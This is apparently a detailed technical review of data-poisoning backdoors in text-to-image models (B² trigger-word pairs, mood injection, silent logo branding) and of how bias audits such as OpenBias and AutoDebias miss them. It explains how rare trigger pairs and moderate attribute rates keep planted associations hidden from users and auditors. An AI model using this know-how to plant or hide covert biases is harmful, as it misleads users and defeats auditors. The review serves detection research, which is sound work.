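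Similarly, with both trigger words for the doctor, the share of images with a dark-skinned person rises from 18.2% to 80.8%. The severity of the split between dark-skinned and not dark-skinned only falls from 0.32 to 0.29, because a split of roughly 20–80 is about as uneven as one of 80–20. OpenBias reports the majority class separately, which would reveal the reversal, but only to someone who knew the previous majority.

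### What a user would see

Poisoned models produce images that match their prompts almost as well as those from clean models. When prompts contained both trigger words, the poisoned models in the first preprint had CLIP alignment scores 0.01 to 0.13 points lower than the clean models. Across all conditions, including single words, the largest gap was 0.21, for "cinematic". The clean models' own scores varied by almost three points depending on the prompts. Alignment scores are therefore not a practical way to identify a poisoned model, even when a clean one is available for comparison.

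The planted attribute also doesn't appear every time. Naseh and colleagues argue that users are more likely to notice a bias as its rate approaches 100%, which gives an attacker a reason to aim for a lower rate. In their measurements with varied prompts, no rate exceeded 80.8%. A user who writes several different prompts about presidents would see some presidents with hair and some without, as they would expect from an ordinary model.

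Repeating one prompt can give a different impression. The revised preprint also reports results for a single fixed prompt per category. The planted attribute appeared in about 94% of these images on average, and in all of them for some categories. A user who keeps generating images from the same prompt might well notice the attribute, such as a president who is always bald.

Naseh and colleagues infer from the alignment scores and the moderate rates that users would not notice the bias. This is plausible, but the inference is based on measurements of images. Testing it would require people to use a poisoned model for a while without knowing it is poisoned.

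How often would users trigger the association at all? The first preprint counts the trigger words in about seven million Midjourney prompts:

| Words | First word | Second word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor + reading | 12,482 | 18,614 | 3 |
| Chinese + eating | 36,504 | 43,265 | 8 |
| Einstein + writing | 2,880 | 12,820 | 2 |
| professor + cinematic | 2,399 | 1,045,940 | 0 |
| president + writing | 6,181 | 12,820 | 2 |

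These words are ordinary, but the pairs are very rare. An auditor who replayed 100,000 random prompts from this collection would have about a 3% chance of including at least one prompt containing both "president" and "writing". Rare pairs also limit the harm, because an association that almost nobody triggers can't spread much propaganda. The published version describes the triggers as common word sequences, which fits the individual words better than these pairs.

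The counts may be too low, though. "Cinematic" appears in 14% of all the Midjourney prompts. If the two words were unrelated, about 336 of the 2,399 prompts with "professor" should also contain "cinematic", yet the preprint reports zero. Users are unlikely to avoid the combination entirely, so the count probably required a stricter match than both words appearing in the prompt, or it contains a mistake. For "president" and "writing", the same calculation gives about eleven prompts instead of two, which is still very few among seven million.

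### Further training on clean images

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, which may weaken a planted association without removing it. Naseh and colleagues tested this for the dark-skinned doctor and Einstein's top hat by training the poisoned models further on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 clean images. The attribute rate fell as the number of clean images rose, but according to the revised preprint, it remained above the clean model's rate even with 50,000.

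The rarity of the pairs may explain part of this persistence. Naseh and colleagues took their clean images for large-scale fine-tuning from the Midjourney collection. At the frequencies they reported, a random 50,000 images from it would contain an average of 0.02 pictures of doctors reading, or about 0.2 by the more generous calculation. Further training would therefore almost never include an ordinary picture of a doctor with a book, and would weaken the association only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but it suggests that the amount of clean data matters less than whether the data include the paired words together.

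An auditor can still find traces of a planted association after later owners have fine-tuned the model in good faith, but the traces are fainter than in the original and closer to what a natural bias could produce. The person who published the fine-tuned copy may also be unaware of the association, so finding it there is weak evidence of who planted it.

### A shift in mood instead of an object

Each B² association involves a feature that a person can point to in the picture. Implicit Bias Injection, which Huang presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, instead changes the picture's mood. Its plug-in module alters the numbers that represent the prompt before they reach the image generator. Depending on the scene, a woman with a tennis racket gets a more serious face, a dog's ears droop, or a building gets sharper edges and a stone-like look.

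Huang used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pairs of images from 1,000 captions about people. Both images in a pair started from the same noise, but only one was made with the module. A newer version of LLaVA then judged whether the image made with the module looked more negative than the other, more positive or similar. It rated that image more negative in 80.2% of pairs with the module for negative mood, and more positive in 83.7% with the module for positive mood.

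Huang also measured a baseline by giving the VLM pairs of identical, unaltered images. It judged 14.4% of these more negative and 6.7% more positive, so it was wrong about a fifth of the time. The shift is still far larger than this error rate, but the VLM's judgments of mood are rather unreliable.

The errors matter more for Stable Diffusion XL, where the VLM called the second of two identical images more positive in 46.9% of cases. This looks more like a judging error than the model's natural tendency to draw cheerful pictures, which is Huang's explanation, because identical images are equally cheerful. The positive module raised the "more positive" share only from 46.9% to 60.9%. The negative module raised the "more negative" share from 1.7% to 35.1%, but almost as many pairs (33.4%) went the other way. On captions about animals, the same module reached 96.4%. The strength of the effect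 thus depends heavily on the model and the subject, and results from one combination may not carry over to another.

The alignment scores barely changed here either. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score was 0.3633 without the module, 0.3637 with the negative module and 0.3602 with the positive one. (Huang reports the score on a different scale from the B² study.) Two existing methods for removing bias also had little effect. One reduced the "more negative" share from 80.2% to 78.2%, and the other reduced it to 79.6%. The second method also cut the alignment score to 0.139, so the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

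Unlike the B² study, Huang's tested human perception directly. Its 24 participants each saw 20 pairs of images, one original and one altered, and judged which was more likely to contain an implanted bias. They chose the altered image 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were unsure about the rest. When asked which image looked more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. So they could sense the mood but did not take it as a sign of tampering. They also saw both versions side by side, which a normal user never does.

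An attribute rate could still capture this kind of shift if the attribute were as broad as "a gloomy mood", but a person or language model would have to propose that attribute, and the VLM would have to judge it consistently. Narrower attributes such as smiling or grey hair would each catch only part of the change. A paired comparison works without naming the attribute in advance but requires a reference model.

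### Logos with no trigger

*Silent Branding Attack*, another CVPR paper from 2025, tests models poisoned to add a logo to their images without a trigger. It uses eight "unseen" logos, presumably ones that the base model had not learned, and six logos of real brands. The models were trained either on large collections of high-quality images or on smaller sets meant to teach them a particular style. The paper reports that the logos appeared at a high rate without any particular words in the prompt, as confirmed by a logo-detection program and human judges, with no loss of image quality or text alignment.

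In a table like the one for the B² pairs, such an association would raise all four rates, including the one with neither word. An auditor wouldn't need to guess any words, but would have to notice that the same small mark keeps appearing. A VLM describing a picture of a hiker may well mention the backpack but not the emblem on it.

The natural rate also differs between the two groups of logos. A model that was never trained on a logo would almost never produce it, so even a handful of clear copies in a thousand images would need an explanation. Famous logos are harder to judge because they are already common in photographs. OpenBias found Apple logos on laptops in images from a standard model, so an auditor would need to know how often they appear there before treating a higher rate in another model as suspicious.

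## Do existing bias audits flag planted associations?

OpenBias has been tested directly on poisoned models at least once. According to Cai and colleagues, the 2025 version of the B² study evaluated it and found that such detectors "struggle to reliably detect the injected bias". The abstract of that version also says that biased images are hard to detect without knowing the bias in advance. The word "reliably" allows for some successes, and the finding doesn't show whether the captions, the questions or the score caused the failures. An auditor would want to know which, because captions are easy to replace, while a faulty score needs a new formula.

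Cai and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to OpenBias's assumption that biases follow natural patterns. This is plausible but hard to act on, because the severity formula doesn't depend on where a bias came from, so a planted red tie counts as much as a natural one. If the assumption causes the failure, it must do so through a specific step of the pipeline, and published measurements make it possible to check most of the steps.

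### When the auditor already knows the trigger

Naseh and colleagues considered the most realistic defender to be one who knows neither the trigger nor the attribute. They thought it infeasible for such a defender to try every combination of words, and left the problem to future research. In their 2024 preprint, they tested an easier task, in which the defender knows both trigger words and wants to confirm that the pair changes the images.

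The test covered the dark-skinned doctor and Einstein's top hat, both in Stable Diffusion 2. For each association, Naseh and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun, and gave all 200 to the poisoned model and to a clean one. They took the images in the compressed numerical form that Stable Diffusion later converts to pixels, and divided them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. If the trigger changes the images, those from prompts with both words should gather in one cluster.

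| Planted attribute | Model | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | Poisoned | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | Clean | 42.6% | 58.7% |
| Einstein's top hat | Poisoned | 16.9% | 53.8% |
| Einstein's top hat | Clean | 39.2% | 37.9% |

The preprint presents these figures as the distribution of the triggered prompts across the two clusters, but no row adds up to 100%. The doctor figures would fit exactly if they were instead the share of each cluster's prompts that contained both words. In the poisoned model, 73 of the 104 prompts in one cluster would then be triggered (70.2%), and 27 of the 96 in the other (28.1%). The clean model would have 54 of 92 and 46 of 108. On this reading, the clusters sort 71% of the prompts correctly in the poisoned model and 58% in the clean one.

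The top hat figures don't fit either reading. If half of all the prompts contain both words, at least one cluster must have a share of 50% or more, but no cluster in the clean model does. The poisoned model is still more skewed than the clean one, as expected, but the exact values are doubtful.

Even the doctor result is modest. The clean model also separates the prompts somewhat, presumably because a doctor who is reading holds a book and other doctors often don't, so the auditor needs a reference model to know how much separation is normal. Counting dark-skinned doctors gives a much larger gap, 80.8% against 18.2%, but the auditor has to know which attribute to count. Clustering doesn't require that, so it could help someone who suspects a pair of words but doesn't know how they change the picture.

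### Metrics tried on deliberately biased models

*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* ran a broader test, on twelve models. Four were the public base models Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF. The other eight were deliberately biased versions of these, one trigger-dependent and one "extreme" version of each. The triggers for the three brands were "burger", "coffee" and "drink". The method captions each image with a model called BLIP and extracts the objects from the caption. As in OpenBias, nobody has to list the biases beforehand.

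The study uses three metrics. The distribution score measures how evenly the object words occur. The method counts each word and rescales the counts so that the rarest word gets 0 and the most common gets 1. It then sorts the rescaled counts ñ and computes the area under their curve:

B_D = Σ (ñ_i + ñ_(i+1)) / 2

If one word is far more common than the rest, the values for the others all shrink towards zero and the area is small, so a lower score means more bias.

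The second metric, Jaccard hallucination, compares the set of objects in the prompt, X, with the set in the description, Y. For each image, it is

1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

and the study averages this over all images. It rises when the model adds objects that the prompt didn't mention or leaves out ones that it did. The third, the generative miss rate, is the share of images that a CLIP classifier judges not to match their prompt.

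The study computed all three on two sets of prompts. One set had 64 COCO captions for each trigger word. The other had 369 general prompts about people, objects and professions, such as "a person wearing a watch", and only 2.4% of them contained a trigger. The table gives the distribution scores for the clean, trigger-dependent and extreme versions, in that order.

| Base model | Prompts with triggers | General prompts |
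|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.1 / 4.3 / 3.7 | 7.1 / 7.8 / 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 14.1 / 8.2 / 5.7 | 5.7 / 7.8 / 7.2 |
| Kandinsky | 10.7 / 5.5 / 2.8 | 4.5 / 9.2 / 5.3 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 10.4 / 9.1 / 5.5 | 6.7 / 6.9 / 14.9 |

When the prompts contained triggers, all three metrics moved in the expected direction for every model. A cutoff of 10 on the distribution score would separate the four clean models from the eight biased ones. On the other two metrics, the scores of clean and biased models overlap. For example, the trigger-dependent DeepFloyd-IF had a lower hallucination score (0.728) than the clean Kandinsky (0.737), so an auditor would need the matching clean model to interpret that score.

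The distribution score failed on general prompts. All four trigger-dependent models scored as less biased than their clean versions, and the extreme version of DeepFloyd-IF scored as the least biased of the twelve models. The study attributes this to the small number of triggered prompts and to the base models' strong bias towards men.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, "man" was the most common word for both the clean and the trigger-dependent version, with 1,326 and 1,328 occurrences. But "cup" rose from 31 to 223, "green" from 29 to 212 and "red" from 127 to 198, probably because of the brands' cups and colours. These words were still much less common than "man", so their increase partly offset the existing bias towards "man", which made the distribution more even and raised the score.

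An auditor with a reference model would learn more from the word counts than from the score, because a sevenfold increase in "cup" and "green" is easy to notice. The increase also seems too large to come only from prompts with triggers. The study generated 72,709 images in 24 sets, or about 3,000 per set if the sets were similar in size, and 2.4% of that is only 72. The planted associations probably also appeared in images from other prompts, which would make these models easier to detect than most of the B² ones.

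Jaccard hallucination and the miss rate rose on general prompts for all eight biased models, but they would probably do little to detect B². The miss rate depends on images failing to match their prompts, and images from the poisoned B² models match their prompts almost as well as images from the clean models do.

The Hallucination score could rise slightly when an object is added. If a prompt names three things and the description of the picture names five, including two from the prompt, there are six different things in total and the score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. If the description also mentions a tie, the score becomes 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. With the tie in an extra 53% of images, the average would rise by about 0.025, roughly the difference between the highest and lowest clean models on the trigger prompts (0.022). Showing a female professor instead of a male one wouldn't change the score, because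 "woman" would replace "man" in the description.

### Captions that rarely contain the pair

These results suggest that an audit works much better when its prompts contain the trigger. OpenBias, by D'Incà and colleagues, uses the same captions to propose biases and to generate images. If no caption contains the trigger, OpenBias neither checks for the planted attribute in the right context nor generates the images that would show it.

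Naseh and colleagues took five of their two-word triggers and searched LAION-400M for captions containing both words. They also counted how many of the matching images showed the attribute they planned to plant. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts, assuming 400 million captions in total.

| Words | Captions with both words | Images that also show the attribute | Expected captions in a random 100,000 |
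|---|---|---|---|
| president + writing | 1,005 | 1 | 0.25 |
| doctor + reading | 791 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Einstein + writing | 88 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Chinese + eating | 1,873 | 58 | 0.47 |
| professor + cinematic | 7 | 0 | 0.002 |

"President" and "writing" appear together in about 2.5 captions per million, so almost four in five random samples of 100,000 captions would contain no caption with both words. OpenBias requires at least 30 captions to test a bias, and an auditor would need to sample about 12 million to find that many with this pair. The whole dataset would yield fewer than 30 captions with both "professor" and "cinematic".

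A more general bias, such as one about hair, could reach the minimum through other captions, but this would hardly help. OpenBias would then test 100 randomly chosen captions. If one of them described a president writing, the planted association would raise the pooled rate of bald men with red ties by about half a percentage point and change the average of the per-caption severity scores by at most 0.01. Someone who read the scores caption by caption might notice the outlier, but with ten images per caption, outliers also occur by chance.

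LAION is only a stand-in for the COCO and Flickr30k captions that D'Incà and colleagues used. Those captions describe everyday scenes, so people reading or eating may be more common in them than in LAION, and Einstein is probably rarer. An auditor can also write new captions about any subject, and a few hundred about presidents at work would probably include some in which the president holds a pen. But the auditor would first need to know that presidents are worth testing.

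The captions probably explain much of the failure, but this has little to do with whether the bias was planted, since OpenBias would also miss a natural bias that appears only with a rare pair of words. Cai and colleagues' explanation fits in a limited sense. Natural biases involving common words have many examples behind them, and everyday captions contain those words, but someone who plants an association can pick a rare pair and supply the examples.

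An auditor who took an association's rate in the training data as its natural rate would suspect clean models as well. Only one of the 1,005 matching images in the dataset (0.1%) showed a bald president with a red tie, but the clean Stable Diffusion XL produced one in 12.0% of images. For the old Chinese person, the figures were 3.1% and 43.9%. Part of the gap may come from captions that contain the words without describing the scene, such as a news headline about a president's writing.

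### Attributes that the language model may not propose

Even with the right captions, OpenBias can only measure an attribute if its language model generates a suitable question. D'Incà and colleagues report that OpenBias proposed and detected gender and race biases on prompts about 36 professions, so it should generate relevant questions for the female professor and the dark-skinned doctor. It probably would for the old Chinese person too, because it often proposes age as a bias for captions about people.

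The other three B² attributes are less likely to be flagged. A caption about a president at his desk might lead to a question about clothes or hair, but the colour of the wall and Einstein's hat are less obvious subjects for a question. An auditor could check this before generating any images by giving the language model a few captions that contain both trigger words and reading the questions it produces.

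Cai and colleagues raise this problem separately in their review of earlier detectors. They argue that open-set pipelines miss fine-grained attributes such as blue hair because they are still limited by their sets of categories. This explanation is more specific than the one about natural patterns, and it can be tested one attribute at a time.

In the bald president example, Naseh and colleagues planted baldness and a red tie together and counted only images with both. They used a VLM to check for each attribute with a separate question. OpenBias would report the two attributes as separate biases. Each attribute must be at least as common as the combination, so neither result would be weaker than a joint one. But the results wouldn't show that the two tend to occur in the same images, which might be more suspicious than either bias alone.

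The explanation about natural patterns fits better at the stage where a language model proposes questions. The model proposes biases that are familiar from its training, while an attacker can choose any attribute. However, three of the six B² attributes fall under gender, race or age, which are among the most familiar categories. If OpenBias also struggled with those, the proposals can't be the only problem.

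### A severity score that falls after poisoning

If the captions contain the trigger and the language model generates exactly the right question, with the classes "yes" and "no", the severity score depends only on how far the split between the two answers is from even. The severity scores in the table come from applying OpenBias's formula to the rates that Naseh and colleagues reported for prompts with both words, not from running OpenBias.

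| Planted attribute | Clean rate | Clean severity | Poisoned rate | Poisoned severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president, red tie | 12.0% | 0.47 | 64.6% | 0.06 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 0.32 | 80.8% | 0.29 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 0.64 | 47.4% | 0.00 |
| Old Chinese person | 43.9% | 0.01 | 68.8% | 0.10 |
| Female professor | 8.6% | 0.58 | 68.5% | 0.10 |
| Yellow wall | 13.5% | 0.43 | 50.2% | 0.00 |

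Poisoning lowers the severity score in five of the six cases. The score for Einstein's top hat falls from the highest in the clean column to almost zero, because the poisoned model draws the hat about half the time. The score rises only for the old Chinese person, to 0.10, which is still low. An auditor who ranked models by severity would mostly rank the poisoned ones as fairer. The distribution score in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* failed on general prompts because it is also based on evenness as the ideal.

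The score falls as an attribute's rate climbs to 50%, then rises again. The bald president would have to appear in more than 88% of images before the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one. An attacker who avoids such high rates to escape users' notice also keeps the severity low.

Severity is higher when the rate is close to 100%, as it can be for a single prompt. Naseh and colleagues generated 1,000 images from "a photo of a doctor reading a book", and all of them showed a dark-skinned doctor, which gives a severity of 1.00. Their professor prompt containing "cinematic" produced a woman 99.4% of the time (0.95). The rate was 88.6% for the president prompt (0.49) and 74.3% for the Einstein prompt (0.18). OpenBias's per-caption scores could reveal some planted associations that the pooled score obscures, if the sample includes a caption that triggers them.

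The number of classes matters too. Suppose there are five hairstyle classes, including bald, and a clean model draws 12% of presidents bald and splits the rest evenly among the other four. Its severity would be 0.01. If a planted association raised the bald share to 64.6% and the other four shares stayed equal, the severity would rise to 0.29. But real hairstyles aren't evenly distributed. If nearly all of the clean model's presidents had short hair, drawing more of them bald could still make the distribution more even and lower the score.

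The severity formula isn't specific to natural biases either, so Cai and colleagues' explanation doesn't really account for this problem. The same thing would happen with a natural bias that made red ties appear in half of all pictures. The problem comes from assuming that every class should be equally common, which is unreasonable for top hats. In their supplement, Cai and colleagues use a different standard and call a model backdoored if an attribute appears far more often than its natural rate. By that standard, the president and doctor associations stand out, with increases of 53 and 63 percentage points, but the auditor must first find out the natural rate.

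### What an open-set audit should catch

Audits should most easily catch planted associations that ordinary captions activate and whose attribute a language model would propose a question about. One example is a model that draws McDonald's packaging whenever the prompt mentions a burger. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* took 64 COCO captions for each of its three trigger words, more than twice OpenBias's minimum of 30. The language model would also need to propose a question about brands, which seems likely enough given that OpenBias found Apple logos on laptops. BLIP's descriptions of the images from the burger prompts mentioned McDonald's 933 times for the trigger-dependent Stable Diffusion 1.5 and never for the clean model.

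If a planted association has no trigger, the choice of captions hardly matters, and detection depends on the attribute. OpenBias would have a fair chance of detecting a skew towards one gender, but probably not an unfamiliar logo, unless the language model happened to generate a question about logos.

The female professor falls in between. Captions with "professor" alone are common enough to collect, the language model would almost certainly generate a question about gender, and that word alone is nearly enough to activate the association. OpenBias would report low severity, but it would also report women as the majority class, which would surprise anyone who knew how the clean model draws professors.

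An auditor who has a reference model could therefore run OpenBias on both models with the same captions and compare the attribute rates, ignoring the severity scores. This would double the number of images but require no change to the captions, the questions or the VLM. For the professor, the comparison would show a rise of 45 percentage points with ordinary captions. For the yellow wall, which hardly leaks with either word alone, it would show almost nothing unless the captions included some about presidents writing.

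## How well does AutoDebias, a detector built for planted biases, work?

AutoDebias avoids two of the problems that OpenBias has with planted associations. Its VLM looks at the images before it names any attribute, so it doesn't have to guess from the caption that a president might wear a red tie. Its severity score measures how far an attribute exceeds an expected rate, so a tie that appears in half of all pictures gets a high score instead of a zero. Cai and colleagues, who presented the tool at CVPR in 2026, report that it detects malicious patterns with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias in the same test.

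The test used only images from poisoned models, so it measures how often AutoDebias finds a planted association, but not how often the tool would flag a clean model.

### From ten images to a list of biases

The auditor starts with a suspect prompt and generates a few images from it, ten in the most accurate setting. AutoDebias sends the prompt and images to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM from Google, and asks it to identify attributes that keep appearing in the images but aren't in the prompt. For each attribute, the VLM also generates up to two counter-attributes for the repair stage. If the attribute is "elderly person", these might be "young person" and "middle-aged person".

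With so few images, some attributes will recur by chance. AutoDebias therefore keeps an attribute only if it appears in at least three images and passes a severity test, which Cai and colleagues write as

Severity(c, a) = Count(c, a) / |I_c| − P_expected(a) > τ

Count(c, a) is the number of images for prompt c that show attribute a, and |I_c| is the total number of images for that prompt. P_expected(a) is the rate at which the attribute should appear, and τ is a threshold, which the published version sets at 0.3.

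Suppose an auditor tests "a president writing a letter" with ten images and the VLM names four attributes. The table uses made-up counts and expected rates.

| Attribute | Images that show it | Expected rate | Severity | Flagged at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald head | 8 of 10 | 10% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Red tie | 9 of 10 | 20% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Man | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Glasses | 2 of 10 | 10% | 0.10 | No |

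The bald head and the red tie pass easily, and the glasses fail both tests. "Man" passes only because the auditor expected an even split between men and women. An auditor who expected 90% men, because most presidents have been men, would get a severity of 0.10 from the same ten pictures and not flag the attribute.

The repair stage then retrains the generator to draw the flagged attributes less often. The generator produces images from the suspect prompts, and a version of CLIP scores them against the flagged attribute and its counter-attributes. Training lowers the first score and raises the others, alternating with ordinary training on LAION-5B images to protect picture quality. The average rate of the planted attributes, as measured by Gemini, fell from 90.1% to 20.4%. Measurements with two other VLMs gave final rates of 11.8% and 15.7%. These are large reductions, although 20.4% is hard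 to reconcile with the "negligible levels" in the abstract. Results for individual attributes also varied between VLMs. For race, Gemini still detected the planted attribute in 43.3% of the repaired model's images, while Qwen-2.5-VL detected it in 6.7%.

### What the detection test measured

For their benchmark, Cai and colleagues used the B² method to plant associations in Stable Diffusion 2. They list 17 scenarios in five categories, but the detection test covers only one scenario from each category, with 30 images each. A larger Gemini model was the judge, and the results are averages over three rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

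| Category and planted association | OpenBias | AutoDebias, 3 images | AutoDebias, 5 images | AutoDebias, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: dark-skinned doctor reading | 46.6 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 98.7 |
| Hairstyles: bald president writing | no score | 58.8 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Headwear: female surgeon in a cowboy hat | 15.6 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 96.2 |
| Facial features: dentist with a moustache | no score | 58.9 | 53.3 | 73.0 |
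| Accessories: Black barista with a sleeve tattoo | no score | 60.4 | 85.2 | 97.1 |
| Average | 31.1 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 91.6 |

The two reported averages cover different categories. OpenBias's 31.1% is the mean of the only two categories where it has a score. AutoDebias averages about 97% on those two, so the gap on the same categories is even wider than the reported averages suggest. Cai and colleagues left the other three categories blank because, they say, OpenBias was not designed for details such as spiky hair or sleeve tattoos. Counting the blanks as zeros would lower its average to 12.4%, which is probably too harsh, since its questions can cover hair and clothes.

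Each category contains a single association, so the 73.0% for facial features reflects only the association between dentists and moustaches. It may mean that VLMs have trouble with small features of the face, or only that the VLM doesn't report a dentist's moustache even when it detects one. Accuracy for the moustache fell from 58.9% to 53.3% when the VLM received five images instead of three. More images should not make the task harder, so differences of a few points are probably noise. Thirty images make only three separate sets of ten, which suggests that the ten-image tests reused the same images in different combinations.

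The accuracy figures look like hit rates, the share of tests in which AutoDebias named the planted attribute. The F1 score also accounts for false positives, because it is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, the share of reported attributes that are correct. With ten images, AutoDebias had an average F1 of 88.7%. If accuracy is the hit rate, precision must have been about 86%, so roughly one in seven reported attributes was not the planted one. Some of these may have been natural biases in Stable Diffusion 2, which would count as mistakes under this scoring.

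### No clean model for comparison

Neither the detection results nor the repair results include an unpoisoned model. Naseh and colleagues measured every attribute rate on both a poisoned and a clean model, so they could show that the planted attributes were unusual. The same control here would have required running the five test prompts through the original Stable Diffusion 2, which comes to 150 images at the benchmark's sample size. Without it, nobody knows how often AutoDebias would report a planted association in a model that has none.

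AutoDebias is likely to report biases in a fair number of clean models. Cai and colleagues instruct the VLM that "The given images must contain biases" and that "Anything implicitly generated consistently is bias". A VLM that follows these instructions has to name a bias even when all ten images come from a clean model, and it will nearly always find a candidate because clean models also produce very repetitive images.

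In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured how much models vary the features that a prompt leaves open, such as the shape of a cookie. They generated images of 100 everyday things with 12 standard models and asked a VLM about these features. In one example, 98% of the cookies were round. The model FLUX.1-dev drew "a princess at a children's party" as a white woman in a dress and tiara every time.

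GRADE's diversity score is one minus OpenBias's severity score, so a lower number means more repetition. The average across the 12 models was 0.57 when Rassin and colleagues pooled several prompts about the same thing, but 0.44 within a single prompt. AutoDebias examines one prompt at a time, where natural repetition is stronger. Repetition also varies by generator, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 scoring 0.51 for single prompts and the newer FLUX.1-dev 0.32. A detector that had few false positives on Stable Diffusion 2 could therefore have many more on a recent model.

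The choice of test images also makes detection easier. Cai and colleagues had people pick images that contained the target bias and leave out ambiguous ones. This suits a test of whether a VLM can recognise a planted attribute, but an auditor's ten images come straight from the generator, and some may lack the attribute or show it unclearly.

All the test prompts already contained the trigger as well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the starting point as "potentially backdoored prompts". An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to run AutoDebias on many prompts, and false positives would accumulate. At a false positive rate of 5% per prompt, for example, testing 10,000 prompts on a clean model would produce about 500 false reports. A poisoned model would produce nearly as many false reports, plus perhaps one or two correct ones.

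### Magicians, detectives and nurses

A test of whether AutoDebias can tell planted biases from natural ones would need examples of both, preferably including some that look alike. In most of the five detection cases, a clean model would seldom draw the planted attribute. Surgeons rarely wear cowboy hats in photographs, and few baristas in a clean model's images would have full-sleeve tattoos, although the tattoos would be less surprising than the hat.

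The wider list of scenarios includes harder cases, where a clean model may well draw the planted attribute anyway. Examples are a top hat on a performing magician, a fedora on a walking detective and a bow tie on a waiter. Another scenario plants an association between a working nurse and a woman, and OpenBias found that an ordinary model drew nurses as almost entirely one gender. In such cases, even a perfect measurement of the attribute rate might not show whether someone had tampered with the model. The magician's top hat would have been a good test of whether AutoDebias can tell planted biases from natural ones, but the detection test didn't include it.

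For the repair benchmark, Cai and colleagues removed some combinations that "factually match reality", such as farmers in cowboy hats. This is sensible, since those associations don't need repair, but it means that people, not AutoDebias, decided which associations were natural. An auditor with a suspect model would need the tool to make that decision or would have to make it by hand for every flagged attribute.

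The repair results are also harder to interpret without a clean model to compare against. Two of the three VLMs detected no top hats after repair, and the third detected them in 16.7% of images. If the clean model gave magicians a top hat in half of its pictures, the repair would have removed a natural association along with the planted one, and the lower rate would still count as a success.

### Where the expected rate comes from

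AutoDebias relies mostly on the severity test to separate planted associations from ordinary ones, because the VLM is instructed to find a bias. The test's result depends on the expected rate, but Cai and colleagues don't explain how they obtained this rate for any attribute.

The notation in AutoDebias suggests that the severity test ignores the concept in the prompt. The desired rate in the general definition of bias depends on both the attribute and the concept, but the expected rate in the severity test depends only on the attribute. The supplement likewise compares an attribute's rate with its "natural marginal distribution", meaning its rate over all prompts. If so, natural associations could be mistaken for planted ones. Top hats are rare across all prompts, so a clean model that draws them on eight magicians out of ten would have a severity of almost 0.8, and AutoDebias would report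 a backdoor.

The B² rates for old Chinese people eating show how much this choice matters. The clean model drew an old person far more often for these prompts than for unrelated ones, and the poisoned model drew one 68.8% of the time. The table shows how often the rate in ten images would exceed a threshold of 0.3, assuming that the VLM counts correctly and the images are independent.

| Source of the expected rate | Expected rate | Clean model flagged | Poisoned model flagged |
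|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, unrelated prompts | 12.2% | 47% | 94% |
| Clean model, same prompts | 43.9% | 2% | 35% |

With the rate from unrelated prompts, AutoDebias would catch the poisoned model almost every time but also flag the clean one in about half of tests. With the rate from the same prompts, it would rarely flag the clean model, but it would need more than ten images or a lower threshold to catch the poisoned one reliably. The same method works much better for the bald president with the red tie, where the clean rate is only 12.0%. It would flag the poisoned model about 90% of the time and the clean one in fewer than one test in 200.

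An auditor without a clean model might estimate the expected rate from the training data. *DIMCIM* (2025) gives this idea some support. It measured which attributes a model trained on the public image collection CC12M draws by default, and compared the results with the model's training images. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. Bowls, for example, were often ceramic and rarely wooden in both. The study selected training images by their content, not their captions, so captions that didn't match the images couldn't distort the result.

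A high correlation doesn't mean the two rates are equal, because a model can exaggerate every skew without changing their order. *DIMCIM* also looked at individual concepts such as bowls. Pairs of words that rarely occur together may have too few training images to estimate a rate.

A language model could also guess the expected rate. It would probably know that magicians often wear top hats, but it would have to guess how often Stable Diffusion 2 draws them that way. The cookies suggest that such guesses could be far off. Someone thinking of real bakeries might expect 70% of cookies to be round, and a clean model that draws 98% of them round would then come within two percentage points of the threshold.

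### The choice of threshold

A table in the supplement to the CVPR paper reports how AutoDebias performs at six thresholds. Its last row gives an automatic score, rounded to two decimal places, for how attractive the repaired model's images are.

| Threshold τ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection F1 (%) | 76.4 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 81.2 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| Planted attribute's rate after repair (%) | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 62.1 |
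| Attractiveness of images | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Cai and colleagues attribute the lower F1 at 0.1 and 0.2 to false positives, in which AutoDebias mistakes a natural correlation for a malicious backdoor. Repairing these harmless attributes also made the images less attractive. This comparison of thresholds is the closest the published results come to testing whether AutoDebias can separate planted biases from natural ones. It suggests that natural attributes in these images usually exceeded their expected rates by less than the planted ones did, so a threshold in between could sort many of them correctly. But the supplement doesn't report how many natural attributes AutoDebias flagged or left unflagged. The F1 at the best threshold is also the same 88.7% as in the main results, so Cai and colleagues seem to have chosen the threshold on the same data they used to report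 performance. This tends to make a detector look better than it would on new models.

The main text of the February 2026 preprint sets the threshold at 0.6, but it reports the same F1 of 88.7% and final rate of 20.4% that the supplement gives for a threshold of 0.3. Most likely the experiments used 0.3 and the preprint contains an error. If the supplement is right, a detector built with the preprint's threshold would have an F1 of only 61.3%.

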